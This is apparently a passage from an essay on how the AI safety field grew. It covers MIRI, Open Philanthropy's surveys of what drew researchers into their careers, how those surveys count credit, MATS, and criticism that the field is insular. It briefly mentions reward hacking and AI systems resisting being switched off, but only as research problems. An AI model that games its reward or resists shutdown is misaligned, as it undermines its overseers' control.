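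By this time MIRI was a small part of the field it had helped to start. In October 2016 its staff could already list safety researchers at Berkeley, Oxford, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, of whom three were then at OpenAI, two were at Google, and only Steinhardt was at a university. Karnofsky had imagined an academic field like string theory, but much of AI safety developed inside the companies that were building AI. Amodei went furthest in this direction by co-founding such a company, Anthropic.

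### Would researchers have listened anyway?

AI improved a great deal during these years, which may explain the change better than any book or conference. Amodei and colleagues opened their paper with recent progress in image recognition, video games, self-driving cars and Go. They suggested that researchers had neglected problems like side effects and reward hacking partly because these become serious only when a system is capable enough and acts in a complicated environment. A film recommender can do little damage by gaming its reward, and few programs in 2005 could do much more. On this view, machine-learning researchers took up Yudkowsky's concerns once their own systems were capable enough for those concerns to matter.

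The events of 2023 fit this explanation well. MIRI had been making much the same argument for about twenty years, but the public paid attention only after millions of people had used ChatGPT. In May 2023 hundreds of experts, including more than 100 professors of AI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. While the 2015 open letter had called for research on avoiding pitfalls, the 2023 statement used the word "extinction", which earlier advocates had often found it wise to avoid.

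Progress in machine learning explains the timing of 2015 less well. The field had been improving quickly since about 2012, and no sudden advance came between the publication of *Superintelligence* and the open letter six months later. The program that beat a champion at Go came the following year. Those months did bring a book, a conference and $10 million. Yet this outreach may have worked only because the technology was improving. If AI had still been making slow progress, the organisers might not have attracted DeepMind's founders or Musk's money.

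MIRI worked on both corrigibility and the Löbian obstacle, and promoted both while AI was improving. Researchers at Berkeley and DeepMind took up corrigibility, which applies to any system that learns from rewards. Few of them took up the Löbian obstacle, which concerns machines that reason by formal proof. Advances in AI seem to have influenced which of the advocates' problems researchers wanted to solve, but someone still had to describe those problems first.

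Researchers might have found some of these problems without help once their own systems began to misbehave. Reward hacking, in which a program earns points in a way its designer never intended, is hard to miss. But people were already writing papers on how to solve the off-switch problem in 2015, when no AI was able to resist being turned off.

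## Which route brought in the researchers

Muehlhauser cited four people and an unfinished survey as evidence when he defended publishing in 2012. Somewhat better evidence exists now, mainly because Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether its grants were working. Its staff asked hundreds of people in late 2020, and again in 2023, what had led them to their careers.

Both surveys covered people trying to prevent global catastrophes or improve the long-term future, so they included pandemic specialists and organisers of effective altruism groups as well as AI safety researchers. Rose thought in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences people reported in 2020 dated from 2015 to 2018, and the 2023 survey mostly covered 2020 to 2022. The answers can show whether the Sequences or Bostrom's work still drew people in years later. They reveal little about who joined the field in 2009,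 and neither survey was designed to settle the early dispute.

### Who answered in 2020

Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. As a rough guide, advisers were to recommend someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being magically barred from the field. People invited to take the survey also had to know effective altruism, or similar ideas, well enough not to find the questions strange. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about.

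Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered. Each received $200 for what was probably about three hours' work. With so few refusals, the main source of bias is the choice of whom to invite.

According to Open Philanthropy, 39% of them had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. These figures are weak evidence for the credentials route because advisers were probably more likely to notice people with impressive credentials. The figures also don't show whether a doctorate helped anyone be taken seriously, or whether they became interested in the subject before or after starting it.

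### What they named

Open Philanthropy staff first worked out how each respondent had discovered effective altruism or a related set of ideas, such as rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk. Someone the respondent knew had played some part in 36% of cases, and a central part in roughly 26%. No single person had introduced more than two respondents. About 4% had started with a class, more than had started with Bostrom's work. All of those classes were in philosophy except one in computer science.

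The share of these respondents who had started with LessWrong or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was somewhat higher than in a larger survey of effective altruists from the same year. The totals depend on how staff sorted the answers. If a respondent heard about the novel from a friend, loved it and went on to LessWrong, staff credited the novel rather than the friend.

The survey then asked respondents what had most increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They listed up to four things in their own words, and later rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. Seven items did well in every analysis staff ran: Bostrom's works, Yudkowsky's works, Peter Singer's works, FHI, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university effective altruism groups. CFAR and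 LessWrong did as well on some measures but worse on others.

This comparison doesn't cleanly separate publishing from teaching rationality, because "Bostrom's works" includes a best-selling book as well as journal papers, and "Yudkowsky's works" could include his two chapters in an academic volume as well as the Sequences. Still, both men's writing had clearly influenced people the funder considered promising.

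Conversations mattered more than either man's supporters tended to assume. When Rose counted direct contact with particular people, organisations received about 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, writing 15%, and groups and forums 10%.

Some of the survey's cost estimates became public through Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from the organisation that runs LessWrong. Open Philanthropy had given each item points for how much it helped, counting respondents with more promising careers more heavily, and compared the points with what the item cost:

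| Item | Approximate cost per point |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong since 2017 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

SPARC is a summer programme that teaches applied rationality to gifted high-school students, so the cheapest and the most expensive items in the table both taught rationality. SPARC relied mostly on volunteers, whose time the estimate doesn't count. Even so, who was taught and at what age may have mattered more than whether the subject was rationality.

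### What a list of options does to the answers

Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published results from the 2023 survey, in which 329 people named the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list. Lightcone published rounded results from another part of the same survey, where people chose their top four from a list:

| Influence | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
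|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 12 | 40 |

When respondents saw a list, LessWrong's total more than tripled and Open Philanthropy's more than quadrupled. The total for Yudkowsky's writing rose by only about a fifth, which suggests that most people it had influenced remembered this without help. A list can remind people of something that mattered, but it can also lead them to name organisations they like. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, and it had funded many of the options. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 people and found that about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one influence without a list and then ranking something they had not named above it.

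When people were asked without a list of options, 12 named Bostrom's writing, nine named Scott Alexander's and nine named FHI. Only six named MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and five named an online course in AI safety, but both were still new. CFAR does not appear in the published results, which include items with as few as five mentions. CFAR had largely stopped running workshops in 2020. But seven people named ESPR, a European summer programme on rationality that grew out of CFAR's work.

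The most common answers were university groups and 80,000 Hours. Both belonged to effective altruism, which barely existed in 2011, and neither was among the routes people argued about then.

### The same hundred researchers, counted three ways

Even honest answers about what brought researchers in can support very different conclusions. In an invented example of 100 AI safety researchers, 30 came through an online forum alone and 20 through papers alone, and none of these 50 would have come otherwise. The other 50 name both. Either would have been enough for 40 of them, but the other ten needed both, perhaps because the forum got them interested and a paper showed them what they could work on.

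| Way of counting | Forum | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who mention it | 80 | 70 |
| Credit split equally when someone names both | 55 | 45 |
| Researchers lost if it had not existed | 40 | 30 |

Without the forum, the field would have lost the 30 researchers who came through it alone and the ten who needed both the forum and papers. Another 40 could have come through either route, so removing only one would not have kept them out. The separate losses therefore add up to only 70 (40 without the forum and 30 without papers), but without either route the field would have lost all 100.

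The right method depends on the question. A historian who wants to know what researchers had read should count mentions. A funder deciding whether to keep the forum open needs to know how many people would be lost if it closed. Halving the forum's mentions gives the right answer, 40, only by luck. The same method gives 35 for papers, when the true figure is 30.

Open Philanthropy used versions of the first two methods. One of its measures counted mentions, and in others its staff sometimes split the credit, for instance giving MIRI and CFAR half each for workshops they had run together. The staff also asked whether something else could have had the same effect, which is the right question for estimating losses. But people can only guess at the answer, and none of the four main measures Open Philanthropy published subtracts those who would have come anyway.

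### People the surveys miss

The surveys mostly contain success stories, as Rose pointed out. If an essay attracts 20 able people and puts off 30, a survey of researchers will include only the 20.

This seems to matter for the rationality-first route. Open Philanthropy found that rationalist organisations and writings drew negative reactions more often than the others did, even among people who had stayed. That is consistent with its staff's comments in 2016 that MIRI's communication put off AI researchers. We can't tell from this how many people left, or whether they would have been any good at the work.

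*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* describes Vael Gates's interviews with close to 100 researchers outside the field about their perceptions of AI safety. It also covers a survey about an AI safety course, which 61 people answered. Because the organisers announced the survey on LessWrong, its sample can't be used to estimate what share of students came from there.

Bigger surveys have the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* reports that 23% of respondents to the 2020 survey of effective altruists reached it through a link from 80,000 Hours, 20% through the Effective Altruism Forum and 15% through local groups. A survey that recruits through 80,000 Hours will tend to overstate that organization's importance. Rethink Priorities warned that such a bias is difficult or impossible to correct without a benchmark, such as an election result or a census, and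 nobody has taken a census of AI safety researchers.

Advertising can greatly affect how many people answer the LessWrong reader survey. *2023 Survey Results* (2024) reports 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. The 98% fall in responses between 2016 and 2020 does not reflect an equal fall in readership. In 2023 the organiser advertised the survey in one place after another and saw responses rise after each announcement.

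Surveys limited to AI safety have their own gaps. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, was designed to study the demographics, personalities and opinions of about 125 alignment researchers, not how they entered the field. MATS asked its former fellows how much it had contributed to their careers, but warned that those who answered were mostly engaged and successful, and that their answers were subjective.

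MATS is well placed to collect better evidence. In summer 2026 it reviewed applications centrally for the first time, instead of leaving each research stream to choose its own fellows. If it scores applicants on a common scale, it could follow those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a large difference five years later would be much stronger evidence of the program's effect than fellows' own accounts.

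### How much one researcher counts

All these figures count each person equally, but the early advocates disagreed about whether numbers mattered at all. Yudkowsky could accept every figure in the surveys and still say that they counted the wrong people. *Rationality, EA and being a movement* describes a version of this disagreement within the community. Some people asked whether a small team of the very best scientists would be more likely to build a nuclear bomb than a much larger group of science enthusiasts. The post argues in response that some of the enthusiasts would become successful researchers.

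Open Philanthropy tried to deal with this by weighting respondents according to the expected value of their careers. One adviser scored all 217 people from their CVs and plans, and others corrected the scores of those they knew. A few people received much higher weights than the rest. Staff stressed that the weights were guesses, and that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones because they'd had more time to do something impressive. The weighting therefore favours whatever influenced people earlier.

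Weighting changed most of the results only moderately. The main exception was OpenAI, which did much better because its employees tended to have high weights and to say their employer had increased their impact. This helps show where talented people were working, but gives little evidence of what had made them interested in safety.

If a handful of people make most of the progress, surveys cannot show which route is best at finding them. If one researcher in 50 is such a person, a survey of 200 would include about four of them, and a single friendship or chance meeting could change the result. A funder would do better to study those four careers in detail.

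### How one route led to another

Bergal collected nine such stories from people who she thought were doing valuable work and who had started work on AI safety within the previous five years. She called the stories cherry-picked to some extent. None of them begins with a journal article, though two begin with a book by a philosopher at FHI.

Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He went to ESPR at 17 or 18, then made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He still expected to work in finance, and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more without committing for life, and put him in touch with people doing the work, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to ask. After a year of internships,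 including at FHI and at Russell's centre in Berkeley, he took a job at Anthropic.

This is close to what Yudkowsky hoped for in 2009, when he wanted to reach readers who had no interest in AI. But it took about seven years and involved a novel, a summer programme, a student group, a careers adviser and two university institutes, which is more than a survey that allows four answers can record.

Marius Hobbhahn's path seems closer to the publishing and credentials routes. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and he later started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety research. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

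Ryan Kidd, who by then was one of the people running MATS, had read the Harry Potter novel and LessWrong in high school. He did not expect human-level AI soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020, while doing a doctorate in physics. So the novel may also have played a small part in Hobbhahn's career, through Kidd, although Hobbhahn would have no reason to mention it. Survey respondents mostly credit whatever influenced them last or is easiest to remember, and the early writings and workshops often came several steps before that.

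The same reasoning can easily give the early advocates too much credit. 80,000 Hours could recommend AI safety partly because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the case for it, but its advisers still had to find people and talk to them. By 2020, a student who had never heard of either man could also have become worried about AI from seeing what AI systems could do.

### A field with its own forums

Social scientists have studied this network as a community rather than asking which part of it recruited whom. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined forums, careers advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They mainly argue that recruitment and research support each other. A typical member might join a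 student group that reads *Superintelligence*, find the forums, choose a career through them, and then read and judge research there.

If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a person who writes a post on LessWrong is teaching, publishing and recruiting at once, so it is a mistake to treat these as separate activities. This also means newcomers learn which questions are important and what counts as a good answer from the people who recruited them. Ahmed and colleagues worry about this because members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where their ideas affect people who never joined.

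The study's source material limits its conclusion. It draws on forums and prizes, so it captures the people who use them but would miss a professor who works on robust image recognition and has never visited LessWrong. It also deliberately leaves out neighbouring groups, such as researchers who work on present-day harms under the name of AI ethics.

The forums have influenced how people talk. Lightcone Infrastructure traces "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, to LessWrong comments, and notes that an interviewer later asked the head of the US Federal Trade Commission for theirs. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, was struck that people he met in China classified the risks much as a LessWrong post would, but said he did not know how much of this was due to LessWrong. Specialists who think about the same systems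 may classify the risks similarly on their own.

Publishing habits also changed. Lightcone estimates that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. Paul Christiano had his own blog, but he published *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. In another fundraising appeal, Lightcone said that the vast majority of public thinking about existential risk from AI had taken place on these two sites, especially before 2022, and that the sites had strongly influenced basically everyone working on the problem.

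That seems inconsistent with the fact that only 12 of 329 people named LessWrong among their main influences, but what shapes researchers' thinking is probably different from what led them to become researchers. A physicist may choose physics because of a teacher and then spend a career reading journals the teacher never mentioned.

### Too much talking to each other?

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer by the journalist Ford, discusses the complaint that the field has become closed off. One reader agreed, arguing that researchers speak mainly to each other and so have never learned to explain their work to anyone else. When they try, the reader wrote, they publish raw technical papers or appeal to billions of future lives, whereas climate scientists at least made their research understandable.

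Some people in the field say money and speed explain why the field is distant from universities. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Ford that academic computer science "is not structured to support" work on the largest models, which by 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips. The AI researcher David Krueger said many people feel they have to join a company to study the best systems. These are good explanations of why experiments moved to industry, but they don't explain why so many arguments that need no computer appear on a forum instead of in a philosophy journal.

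Lightcone responds that the forums made the field more open. It says that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment research from public sources, because the main ideas passed between a few people in conversation, and that by 2020 20 to 30 hours with the best posts were enough. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

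Other insiders think the culture attracts too narrow a range of people. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that effective altruists and rationalists have prized original research by a "lone genius" over building organisations and managing people. Rationalists call the first "wizard power" and the second "king power". If this is right, the early emphasis on finding exceptional thinkers still influences who feels welcome.

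Lightcone itself makes the frankest criticism. In the same appeal where it describes itself as perhaps the most cost-effective organisation in its field, it says that the wider community has probably done harm of "comparable magnitude" to the good, and that the overall balance is unclear. Bergal is more optimistic about work to expand the field, but accepts that it can misrepresent ideas, alienate people who might have been sympathetic, and give power to people who do damage. Her example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, whose foundation had given large sums to related causes.

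In a LessWrong thread on the abstract of Ahmed and colleagues' study, one of the first commenters criticized the writing without discussing the argument. The commenter found the blocks of text hard to read, couldn't find the main point, and thought abstracts should be much shorter or broken into paragraphs.
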